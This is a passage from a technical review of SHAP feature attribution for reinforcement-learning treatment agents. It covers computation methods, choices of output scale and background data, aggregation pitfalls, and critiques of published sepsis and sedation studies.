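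The word "interventional" can be misleading because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the intervention is on the classifier's inputs, not on the patient. Raising a patient's blood pressure would probably change other measurements too, whereas interventional SHAP changes only the blood pressure entry in a table. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal Shapley values" for this reason.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula, but they suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to using the interventional formula. The conditional version is hard to estimate because few states match exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. A dataset may contain nobody else of that height, so the "average" would be one person's prediction. Analysts can accept near matches or train another model to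 estimate the conditional average, but both add errors that are hard to measure. A paper that cites the 2017 definition may therefore report values computed differently.

### The treatment example in full

In the treatment example the features are independent, so there is only one set of coalition values to work out. The classifier outputs 1 for "give" and 0 for "withhold". The table shows the coalition values for two patients who both have low blood pressure but differ in lactate.

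| Known features | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pressure only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lactate only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pressure and lactate | 1 | 0 |

Knowing whether it is night never changes any of these numbers, so night shift gets a SHAP value of zero for both patients. The contributions of pressure and lactate depend only on which of the two comes first, and each comes first in three of the six possible orders.

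For the patient with high lactate, learning the pressure first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5. Learning it after the lactate raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The SHAP value for pressure is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.375$$

Lactate plays the same role, so its value is also 0.375. The three values add up to 0.75, which is the prediction (1) minus the average (0.25).

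For the patient with normal lactate, learning the pressure first still raises the expected output by 0.25. But once the lactate is known, the output is already 0 and the pressure makes no difference. Lactate lowers the output by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after the pressure. So

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.125 \qquad \phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5) = -0.375$$

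These add up to −0.25, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average.

Pressure has a SHAP value of +0.125 even though, when lactate is normal, changing the pressure alone can't change the action. The value is positive because a patient with low pressure and unknown lactate is more likely than average to be treated. A nonzero SHAP value for one decision therefore doesn't prove that changing the feature alone could have changed that decision.

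Each feature's SHAP value of 0.375 can be broken down using the simple games from the uniqueness proof. For the patient with high lactate, knowing the pressure alone adds 0.25, knowing the lactate alone adds 0.25, and knowing both adds a further 0.25 beyond the sum of the two. Each feature gets its own 0.25 plus half of the joint amount. A reader can't tell from the total that the agent requires both signs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee also define SHAP interaction values, which report the two parts separately, as 0.25 for each feature's own effect and 0.125 for its half of the interaction.

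### Exact enumeration and sampling

The most direct algorithm follows the formula. The analyst lists every coalition and computes its value by filling in the unknown features from each background state and averaging the classifier's outputs. Each feature's SHAP value is then the weighted sum of its differences. However, $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. Three features have eight, but the 17 clinical features in Zhang and colleagues' steroid agent would have 131,072. With 200 background states, explaining a single decision would take about 26 million classifier predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

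To reduce computation, the analyst can draw some orders at random, add the features one at a time in each order, and average each feature's changes. The estimates add up to the right total because the values from each order do, but they vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues recommend pairing each sampled coalition with its opposite. For a sampled order, this means also adding the features in the reverse order. In the treatment example, any order and its reverse together give the exact SHAP values, because pressure comes before lactate in one and after it in the other.

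### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. It has four steps:

1. Sample a number of coalitions, each written as a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown).
2. Estimate the value of each coalition by filling in the unknown features from the background data and averaging the classifier's outputs.
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
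4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the coalition value from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the SHAP values.

For a coalition with $|S|$ of the $n$ features, the weight is

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression has to fit the average and the actual prediction exactly. Otherwise, very small and very large coalitions count most. With 17 features, a coalition of one feature has 6,435 times the weight of a coalition of eight. Small coalitions show what a feature does almost alone, and large ones show what it adds when nearly everything else is known.

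With three features, the six coalitions between empty and full each have a weight of 1/3. For the patient with low pressure and high lactate, the regression must equal 0.25 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full one. The best fit gives 0.375 to pressure, 0.375 to lactate and 0 to night shift, as before. The fit isn't perfect, since it predicts 0.625 when only the pressure is known and the true coalition value is 0.5. No set of coefficients could do better overall, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a rule that requires both low pressure and high lactate.

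Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. In practice it includes only a sample of them, so the result is an estimate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a version of KernelSHAP with paired coalitions was the most efficient sampling method on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that used more of their samples on the features whose effects varied most did better.

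KernelSHAP needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on the agent itself, without a surrogate. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues) uses it this way on agents that control simulated robots. But it is slow. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that, for a tree model of kidney disease with 333 features, general-purpose sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce precise values.

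### TreeSHAP

If the surrogate is a random forest or a set of boosted trees, TreeSHAP can compute the values directly from the structure of the trees, without sampling coalitions. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced the method. It has two modes, which differ in how they treat unknown features.

The path-dependent mode needs no separate background data. To find a coalition value, it works down from the top of a tree, following the matching branch when the tree tests a known feature. When the tree tests an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training states that went that way. For example, in the tree that tests pressure and then lactate, if only lactate is known, and it is high, half of the weight goes down the normal-pressure branch and ends at 0. The other half goes down the low-pressure branch, then the high-lactate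 branch, and ends at 1. The coalition value is 0.5, as in the table.

Repeating this for every coalition would still take $2^n$ walks. The fast version sends all the coalitions down the tree together. At each node it tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that get there, because the Shapley weight depends on size. At each leaf it uses those proportions to calculate how much the leaf adds to each feature's SHAP value. Additivity lets the method handle each tree separately and then combine the results. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of $D$, the work falls from the order of $TL2^n$ to $TLD^2$. With 17 features and a depth of 6, the last factor falls from 131,072 to 36. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

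The interventional mode compares the state with one background state at a time. Where both would take the same branch, the algorithm follows it. Where they would take different branches, it explores both and records which feature caused the split and which of the two states each branch belongs to. Every leaf it reaches therefore corresponds to some features from the patient and some from the background state, and a simple formula gives each feature's credit. The algorithm then averages over the background states. For the patient with low pressure and high lactate, there are four kinds of background state:

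| Background state | Pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure, normal lactate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low pressure, normal lactate | 0 | 1 |
| Normal pressure, high lactate | 1 | 0 |
| Low pressure, high lactate | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two modes agree here because the features are independent. When they aren't, path-dependent values can depend on the order of the classifier's tests. Suppose each warning sign is still present half the time, but lactate is high in 80% of states with low pressure and in 20% of states with normal pressure. One tree tests pressure first and another tests lactate first, and both reproduce the agent's decisions perfectly. For a patient with both signs, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives pressure 0.45 and lactate 0.15 with the pressure-first tree, and the reverse with the lactate-first tree. Interventional TreeSHAP gives 0.3 to each feature with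 either tree.

The path-dependent mode goes wrong because, when the only known value is high lactate, the pressure-first tree still sends half the weight down each pressure branch, even though 80% of patients with high lactate have low pressure. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to this hidden assumption of independence. The mode is meant to estimate conditional SHAP values, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that it does so imperfectly, and that only the interventional mode depends solely on the model's inputs and outputs. An analyst studying an agent through a surrogate should therefore usually prefer the interventional mode. The agent doesn't contain the surrogate's trees, so the order of their tests is no evidence of how the agent decides.

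Software defaults make it easy to use one mode without noticing. According to its current documentation, the SHAP package's tree explainer uses the interventional mode if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Another package, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode. Readers need to know which mode a paper used, so reporting only that it used TreeSHAP is not enough.

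### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier usually produces a probability for each action, but boosted trees compute it from log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.99. By default, the SHAP package gives SHAP values in log-odds for a two-class boosted-tree model from XGBoost and in probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn. The same code may therefore give values on different scales for different surrogates.

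The scale matters because log-odds magnify changes in probability near 0% and 100%. Lowering the chance of treatment from 1% to 0.1% changes the log-odds by 2.3 but makes almost no practical difference. Raising it from 30% to 70% changes which action is most likely, yet changes the log-odds by only 1.7.

The scale can even reverse the order of two features. Suppose the surrogate gives odds of treatment of 1 to 100 when neither warning sign is present. Low pressure multiplies the odds by 15 and high lactate multiplies them by 12. For a patient with low pressure and normal lactate, the results are:

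| Output | Average | Pressure | Lactate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.01 | +1.35 | −1.24 | −1.90 |
| Probability | 0.22 | +0.11 | −0.20 | 0.13 |

Pressure has the larger SHAP value in log-odds, but lactate has the larger one in probability. On the log-odds scale, each sign contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other. On the probability scale, treatment becomes likely only when both signs are present, so a normal lactate removes most of the chance of treatment. Log-odds values describe how the classifier added up its evidence. A policy reviewer usually cares more about what made the action more or less likely, which probability values measure.

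Lundberg and colleagues (2019) explain that there is no simple way to convert one set of values exactly into the other, so the analyst has to compute them again. For tree models, the SHAP package can explain probabilities only in the interventional mode. It can also explain the classifier's error on each state, to show which features helped the classifier match the agent's recorded action.

Whichever output the analyst chooses, it comes from the surrogate. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, a probability of 0.13 reflects the surrogate's uncertainty about the agent's action, not uncertainty in the agent's policy.

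The SHAP package can check that the values and the average add up to the model's output. This catches some programming errors, such as comparing log-odds with probabilities. It is a weak test of anything else, since a set of values that assigned the whole 0.75 to night shift would also pass.

### Several actions

A classifier with several actions has a separate set of SHAP values for each action. Zhang and colleagues' agent uses 17 features and chooses among ten dose levels, so one decision has 170 values. A statement such as "lactate had a SHAP value of 0.2" is incomplete unless it names the action. In the treatment example, the values for "withhold" are the values for "give" with the signs reversed.

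The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 in every state, so each feature's SHAP values across the actions add up to zero. Because SHAP values are additive, the analyst can also add a feature's values for several actions to get its value for the group. Suppose low pressure has values of −0.4 for no drug, +0.1 for a low dose and +0.3 for a high dose. Its value for giving any drug is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and it raises the probability of the high dose by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 more than that of the low dose. For an agent with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, adding the values for the five combinations that share a vasopressor level gives the values for that level. These sums work for probabilities but not for the log-odds of each action.

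Some agents set several quantities at once instead of picking one action from a list. One of Engelhardt and colleagues' simulated robots receives 27 measurements and sets the force at eight joints. Each joint has its own 27 SHAP values, one per measurement, which makes 216 in total. For each joint, the average force plus the sum of its 27 SHAP values equals the force the agent chose.

### Choosing the background data

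SHAP values compare a decision with the average prediction over the background data, so they depend on which background is used. For the patient with low pressure and high lactate, pressure and lactate each get 0.375 when the background contains all patients. If it contains only patients with low pressure, the average output is 0.5, so pressure gets 0 and lactate gets 0.5, even though the agent and the patient are the same. The first set of values explains why this patient got the drug when most patients don't, and the second explains why this patient got it when half of the patients with low pressure don't.

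Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two inputs, which is also the rule in the treatment example. When both inputs are 1, SHAP splits the credit equally if the reference is (0, 0) and gives it all to the second input if the reference is (1, 0), and neither result is an error.

The choice of background data matters for clinical agents because many datasets contain only patients who were already ill. If the background is patients in septic shock, nearly all of them have low blood pressure, so low blood pressure will get a small SHAP value for any treatment decision. A reviewer who didn't know this might conclude that the agent ignores blood pressure. The path-dependent mode of TreeSHAP has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the background is the classifier's training data.

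A reasonable default background is a broad sample of the states in which the agent is supposed to act. A narrower background is useful when the reviewer has a specific comparison in mind, such as patients with the same diagnosis who didn't get the drug. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background states for the interventional mode, and the R package kernelshap uses 200 rows by default, according to its CRAN guide. Smaller samples are faster but make the values less stable.

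## Combining the values across the test data

A set of SHAP values explains one decision, but a judgement about a policy has to cover thousands of them. The usual summary is global importance, a feature's average absolute SHAP value over the test states:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\phi_j^{(n)}\big|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(n)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in test state $n$, and $N$ is the number of test states. In the treatment example, night shift always has a SHAP value of zero. The other two features have these values in the four equally common combinations of pressure and lactate:

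| Blood pressure | Lactate | SHAP value of pressure | SHAP value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Low | Normal | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Normal | High | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Normal | Normal | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Signed average | | 0 | 0 |
| Global importance | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pressure therefore shifts the predicted chance of treatment by 25 percentage points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down.

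Averaging the SHAP values without first dropping their signs would make all three features look equally irrelevant. SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction, so if the features are independent and the test states resemble the background data, the signed values average to about zero for every feature of any model. A signed average well away from zero may only mean that the test states differ from the background. If the analyst tested only patients with low pressure, for instance, the signed average for pressure would be +0.25.

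### Reading the plots

The simplest plot is a bar chart in which the length of each bar is one feature's global importance. It doesn't show the direction of an effect or how features combine. By default it shows at most ten bars, according to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*, so a chart for Zhang and colleagues' 17-feature steroid agent could leave out seven features.

Lundberg and colleagues proposed two more detailed plots in 2018. The summary plot, or beeswarm, has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each test state. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high (red) or low (blue). Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so the row is thick where effects are common and thin where they are rare. If the red dots are on the right and the blue ones on the left, high values of the feature raise the output.

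A dependence plot shows one feature, with a dot for each case, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In a model of death risk that Lundberg and colleagues trained on 14,407 people, the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure of 180 ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 between people, in units of log risk. Such vertical spread means that the feature interacts with others. When the researchers coloured the dots by age, they found that age explained most of the spread, because the model added more risk for high blood pressure in younger people.

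The three agents from the introduction, whose bar charts are identical, show how much the other plots add. The original agent treats patients with both warning signs, the reversed agent those with neither, and the lenient agent those with at least one. The SHAP values of blood pressure are:

| Agent | Low pressure, high lactate | Low pressure, normal lactate | Normal pressure, high lactate | Normal pressure, normal lactate |
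|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Reversed | −0.125 | −0.375 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Lenient | +0.125 | +0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

A beeswarm reveals the reversed agent, because that agent's low-pressure dots are on the left. But it can't distinguish the original agent from the lenient one. For both, half of the low-pressure dots are at +0.125 and half at +0.375, and the normal-pressure dots are at the corresponding negative values. An expert could approve the beeswarm without knowing whether the agent requires both signs or only one.

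A dependence plot coloured by lactate separates the two agents. Among patients with low pressure, the higher dots belong to those with high lactate for the original agent and to those with normal lactate for the lenient agent. According to SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation, the software can pick the colouring feature automatically by looking for the strongest interaction. It may be safer for the analyst to also choose pairs of features that matter clinically.

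Distances on a dependence plot can still differ from the change that switching the feature would cause. For the original agent, the SHAP value of pressure rises by 0.25 among patients with normal lactate, where the true change is 0, and by 0.75 among those with high lactate, where the true change is 1. SHAP interaction values separate the +0.25 that low pressure always contributes from the 0.125 that lactate adds or removes. Lundberg and colleagues advise computing these values to confirm what causes the vertical spread, since colouring the points can only suggest the cause.

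### Several actions

Each action has its own SHAP values and therefore its own feature importances. MathWorks' *plot* function, for example, draws a mean absolute Shapley value for every feature and class. Many analysts would prefer a single ranking, but they can easily merge the values incorrectly.

To get a feature's importance for a group of actions, the analyst should add its signed SHAP values across those actions and then take the absolute value of the sum. Suppose two actions have the same vasopressor level but different fluid doses, and heart rate raises the probability of one action by 0.3 and lowers that of the other by 0.3. Heart rate's importance for that vasopressor level is zero, but adding the absolute values would give 0.6.

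Common actions also dominate any simple total. If an agent takes an action in half of all states, a perfect classifier's output for that action differs from its average by 0.5. If the agent takes the action in 1% of states, the average difference is only about 0.02. SHAP divides this difference among the features, so those behind a rare, drastic treatment will come low in a merged ranking. A separate ranking for each action avoids this.

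Qian and colleagues show one bar per feature for MsPacman, so a reader can't tell which of the nine moves a feature affected. Their formula for agents that always pick the same action in a given state also treats action numbers as quantities, as the linear regression that predicted an action's index did. A feature that switched the agent from move 1 to move 8 would get seven times the credit of one that switched it from move 1 to move 2. Their other formula, which uses the probability of each action, avoids this problem.

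For agents that set several quantities at once, such as the forces at a robot's joints, Engelhardt and colleagues compute the importance of each feature for each action dimension, divide it by the standard deviation of that action, and average the results:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{A} \sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{I_{j,a}}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $A$ is the number of action dimensions, $I_{j,a}$ is the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ for dimension $a$, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the agent's actions along that dimension. Without dividing by $\sigma_a$, the ranking would be determined by the dimension with the largest numbers. Suppose an agent sets fluid in millilitres, with a standard deviation of 500, and a vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If lactate has an importance of 200 for the fluid and 0.04 for the vasopressor, the plain average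 is about 100, and the vasopressor has almost no influence on it. After the division, both importances are 0.4.

The formula gives every dimension equal weight, though some may matter more than others. It also magnifies small variations in a dimension that the agent hardly changes, and it is undefined if the agent never changes it. It can also hide features that matter for only one dimension. In Swimmer, a simulated robot with two motors, Engelhardt and colleagues found that the sideways speed of the robot's tip had a large effect on one motor and almost none on the other. With eight joints, a feature with an importance of 0.8 for one joint and zero for the rest would get 0.1, the same as a feature with 0.1 for all eight. The full table of features and dimensions is therefore worth printing next to the combined ranking.

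### SHAP values over time

An agent's decisions come in sequences, so researchers often plot SHAP values over time instead of averaging them. According to Saulières, researchers who apply SHAP to whole policies usually plot a coloured curve for each feature over one episode. A plot like this can show when a feature mattered, which an average can't.

Engelhardt and colleagues warn against interpreting such curves without looking at the action. In their plot of Swimmer, the SHAP value of the tip's sideways speed drops steeply around step 10 and jumps back around step 25, and so does the motor's force. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the action and its average, so when the action jumps, at least one SHAP value must jump too. The correct reading is that the tip's speed makes a large contribution throughout, with the same sign as the force, not that it has a major positive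 effect and then a major negative one.

The treatment example shows the same effect. Suppose a patient has high lactate all day and their blood pressure falls at noon, so the agent starts the drug. The SHAP value of pressure jumps from −0.375 to +0.375, but its absolute size stays the same, so pressure is equally important in the morning and the afternoon. The SHAP value of lactate rises from +0.125 to +0.375, even though the patient's lactate hasn't changed. A jump in a feature's SHAP curve therefore doesn't show that the feature changed. Plotting the action and the raw measurements above the SHAP curves makes these cases easy to spot.

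### A rare rule that the average hides

Lundberg and colleagues point out that a single importance score mixes the size of an effect with the number of cases it applies to. In their model of death risk, blood protein had a low global importance, but high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. The bar chart did not show this, but in the beeswarm plot those people formed a long tail of red dots.

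Such effects matter more when the model is choosing treatments. Suppose the treatment agent has one more rule, which is to withhold the drug from any patient with many other illnesses. This is true in 1% of states and independent of the other features. The agent's output is now the product of three things: low pressure, high lactate and the absence of many other illnesses. Let $p$, $l$ and $c$ stand for them, each coded as 1 or 0, so that $c$ averages 0.99. The SHAP value of the illness feature is

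$$\phi_{\text{illness}} = (c - 0.99)\left[\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{l}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,pl\right]$$

The four terms in the bracket cover the cases where the analyst knows neither pressure nor lactate, only pressure, only lactate, or both. The bracket averages 0.25 over all states. The first factor is −0.99 for the 1% of patients with many illnesses and +0.01 for everyone else, so its average absolute value is 0.0198. The feature's global importance is 0.0198 × 0.25, or about 0.005. The same calculation for blood pressure gives 0.2475, 50 times as large.

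The SHAP values are very different for a patient with both warning signs and many other illnesses. The illness feature has a value of −0.58, while pressure and lactate have +0.165 each, so illness is the main reason the agent withholds the drug. Such patients account for 25 of every 10,000 states, and they may be the ones who die because of the agent's decisions.

A rare rule can be lost before anyone computes a SHAP value. A surrogate classifier that missed the rule entirely would still match the agent in 99.75% of states, but the importance of illness would then be exactly zero. The test sample also has to include patients whose treatment the rule changes. Engelhardt and colleagues computed their importances from 1,000 randomly chosen states, which is a reasonable number for stable averages, but a sample of that size would have about an 8% chance of including no such patients.

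### When an importance of zero is misleading

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that a feature the model clearly depends on can have a global importance of exactly zero, even when SHAP values are calculated exactly for every state in the data. In their example, two features always take values that lie on a ring, but many of the combinations that interventional SHAP feeds to the model fall off it. The researchers chose the model's outputs for those combinations so that one feature's SHAP values were zero everywhere on the ring. Because they constructed the example deliberately, it proves that the failure is possible but does not show that it is common in ordinary classifiers.

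They propose shuffling each column of the data separately, then computing the SHAP values on the shuffled table and averaging them. They prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the feature has no effect on the model's predictions for those combinations. They also prove that a small average on the shuffled data means the feature has a small effect on the predictions. This result holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the SHAP values poorly. However, the shuffled table may contain patients who could not exist.

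Shuffling doesn't solve the problem of the rare rule. The features in the treatment example are already independent, so the importance of illness stays at 0.005. Dropping the feature would change the prediction in only one state in 400, so any average would show a small effect, which makes an average the wrong measure if the patients in those states die.

### Reporting more than the average

An analyst can recover much of the detail lost in the average by reporting importance separately for smaller groups of states. The table does this for the agent with the illness rule, using all patients as the background data for every group.

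| Test states | Share of all states | Pressure | Lactate | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| Drug withheld | 75.25% | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.005 |
| Both warning signs | 25% | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.012 |
| Many other illnesses | 1% | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.248 |
| Both warning signs, drug withheld | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.578 |

Splitting by action alone doesn't help, and neither does looking at all patients with both warning signs. Illness comes first only in the last two rows. An analyst who didn't already suspect the rule could find the last group by asking doctors beforehand which patients they would expect to treat, and checking the ones the agent left untreated.

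The analyst can also give each group its own background. If the analyst splits the original agent's states by lactate and uses a separate background for each half, pressure gets an importance of 0.5 when lactate is high and 0 when it is normal, which matches the agent's rule exactly. With a common background, the figures are 0.375 and 0.125. But a separate background gives no credit to the feature that defines the group. If the background contains only patients with many other illnesses, every SHAP value in that group is zero, because the agent never treats them. Zeros for some of the sickest patients should prompt a closer look.

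Several tools automatically search for useful ways to split the data. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, scores how much variation each average curve hides and uses the score to decide which features need splitting. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that a model's learned bias can show in individual explanations but disappear from global ones. *GRANITE* (2026) reports that average absolute values from interventional and conditional SHAP disagreed on artificial data in which some features interacted and others were dependent. They agreed once the data was divided into suitable regions.

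An analyst can also group states by their SHAP values, which brings together decisions with similar explanations. *K-SHAP* (Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2023) applied this to stock-market orders whose senders were anonymous. The researchers trained one model to imitate all the traders, computed SHAP values for each order and clustered the orders by those values. In a simulated market, where they knew who had sent each order, the clusters matched the traders' strategies about twice as well as clusters from earlier methods did. The same technique could be used to look for different grounds behind one agent's decisions.

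However, automatic searches tend to find large groups first. SHAP can split test states into a chosen number of groups with a decision tree that separates their SHAP values as well as possible. With two groups, the tree in the example would split on pressure or lactate, because splitting on illness accounts for only about a hundredth as much of the variation.

The maximum and tails of the SHAP values can reveal small groups without splitting the data. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that the default order favours broad effects over rare, large ones, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead. In its census data, age has the highest average importance for predicting income, but capital gain has the largest effect on any one person's prediction. In the treatment example, sorting by the maximum puts illness first, at 0.58, ahead of pressure and lactate at 0.37.

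A maximum can come from a single odd state or an error in the surrogate, so SHAP recommends the 95th percentile instead. But the 95th percentile leaves out the top 5% of values, so it misses a rule that affects fewer than 5% of states. The illness rule covers 1% of states, and the 95th percentile for illness is just 0.006. For safety reviews, it is better to keep the maximum and inspect the states that produce it.

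Finally, global importance depends on how often each kind of state appears in the test data. Suppose the analyst keeps the original agent and background, but only 10% of the test states have high lactate. Pressure's importance falls from 0.25 to 0.15 while lactate's stays at 0.25, so lactate now ranks above pressure instead of tying with it.

In hospital data, long stays have the same kind of effect. With one state every four hours, a patient who stays for 20 days contributes 120 states, and one who dies after a day contributes six. A plain average gives the first patient 20 times the weight of the second. Averaging within each patient first gives them equal weight. A third option is to weight states by how often the agent would reach them if it chose the treatments. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* uses weights of this kind to fill in unknown features. Each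 option can be reasonable, but a reader can't interpret a ranking without knowing which one the analyst used.

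## Judging whether the important features are sensible

Once the features are ranked, someone has to decide whether a good doctor would use the ones at the top. In the best-known clinical cases, the researchers who built the agent made this judgment themselves, after seeing the ranking.

### Four clinical studies

Komorowski and colleagues did an earlier version of this check, using importance scores from random forests instead of SHAP values. They trained forests to predict from a patient's measurements whether the doctors gave fluids or vasopressors, and whether the AI Clinician would have given them. They then estimated how much each measurement contributed to the predictions. Their main paper has only two sentences on this analysis, and in the second they conclude that the agent relied mainly on sensible parameters.

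The scores could support only part of that conclusion. Like a SHAP ranking, they don't show the direction of any effect. The labels also left out the dose, although much of the disagreement between the agent and the doctors was about dose. When a doctor's vasopressor dose differed from the agent's, the doctor's was lower 75% of the time.

Lee and colleagues gave their sedation agent 35 features, and used boosted trees from the LightGBM package as surrogates for the agent and the doctors. The same four features ranked highest for both: inspired oxygen, heart rate, temperature and platelets. The next features were propofol (another sedative) and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness) for the doctors, and bilirubin, which rises when the liver is failing, for the agent.

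Two policies can have nearly the same feature ranking and choose very different doses. The agent and the doctors have the same top four features, but among patients who developed delirium, the doctors gave 0.236 micrograms per kilogram per hour on average and the agent recommended 0.117.

Lee and colleagues also split the admissions into four groups, according to whether the doctors' doses were close to the agent's and whether the patient developed delirium. They trained separate trees for each group and interpreted the rankings as follows:

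- In the groups with delirium, inspired oxygen and body temperature ranked high, and the researchers suspected the model of overemphasising them.
- Where the doses differed and delirium occurred, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and blood acidity ranked high. The researchers took this as recognition of inflammation and metabolic disturbance.
- Where the doses differed and delirium did not occur, inspired oxygen, systolic blood pressure and carbon dioxide ranked high. The researchers suggested that the model was missing the inflammation and the metabolic disturbance.

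They then described oxygenation as a primary factor for patients both with and without delirium. So they treated a high rank for inspired oxygen as a possible fault in one place and a reasonable finding in another. They also discussed the trees' top features as predictors of delirium, although the trees predicted doses. The agent had no access to which patients would later develop delirium, so it had no separate policy for them. Differences between the groups' rankings must therefore come from which patients were in each group or from how the trees were fitted.

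A third analysis produced a different ranking again. Lee and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with combinations that summarise how they vary together. They kept enough combinations to cover 90% of the variation and computed SHAP values for those. For the agent, the most important combination mainly reflected norepinephrine and dopamine, which support blood pressure. The second reflected the sedative midazolam and the painkiller morphine, and the third reflected breathing rate and temperature. For the doctors, the first two were in the opposite order. None of the four drugs was among the top four features in the ordinary ranking. An expert judging this agent could be shown a chart led by oxygen or one led by blood-pressure drugs, and might approve of both. Lee and colleagues' warning that the approach is indirect applies to both charts.

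Kalimouttou and colleagues examined SHAP values at the moments when their agent recommended adding a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to norepinephrine. The four most important features were the time since shock began, the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24), the norepinephrine dose and lactate. The main text refers readers to a supplement for the method and does not specify whether the values came from the agent itself or a surrogate.

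Three of those four features also appear in the agent's reward. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review for intensive-care clinicians, the agent earned 3 points when the SOFA score fell over the next six hours, and 1 point each when lactate or norepinephrine use fell. An agent trained to lower these three numbers will probably use their current values, so the ranking may partly reflect the designers' choice of reward.

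Blood pressure was also in the reward, but it is missing from the top four. This seems odd, because guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays too low despite norepinephrine. The omission could be a serious flaw. But doctors adjust norepinephrine to keep blood pressure steady, so the dose may already provide the information that blood pressure would otherwise provide. Both interpretations are reasonable, and we can't tell from the ranking which is right.

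The ranking also doesn't show the agent's most distinctive behaviour. In the external data, the agent started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors did so in 31%. It also started at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute), a lower SOFA score (7 against 9) and a lower lactate (2.5 against 3.6 mmol/L). An expert could agree that all four features matter and still think the agent used far too much vasopressin. Nor can a ranking show that a feature is missing from the data. The Bottom Line notes that the agent lacked information doctors may use at the bedside, such as heart ultrasound and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin.

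In the steroid study, gender and three vital signs ranked highest for both the agent and the doctors. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent used "clinically recognizable physiological information", but warned that SHAP does not establish causes. They describe no surrogate model in the main text, although SHAP values for the doctors require some model of what the doctors did. They also interpret "prior glucocorticoid exposure" as reflecting treatment history, but it is not among the 17 features they list for the agent.

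They support the ranking with two comparisons. First, they compare it with the doctors' ranking, which it resembles. But they trained the agent on the doctors' records with conservative Q-learning, which favours actions found in those records, so some resemblance was likely whether or not the policy was good. Lee and colleagues also used conservative Q-learning. Second, they compare the ranking with earlier studies in which vital signs were the main predictors of outcomes in sepsis. Those studies addressed which patients would do badly, not how much steroid to give.

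### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The most detailed public argument about this kind of evidence took place in early 2019. Jeter and colleagues called the AI Clinician's importance analysis "misleading at best", and its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The two groups disagreed about four things.

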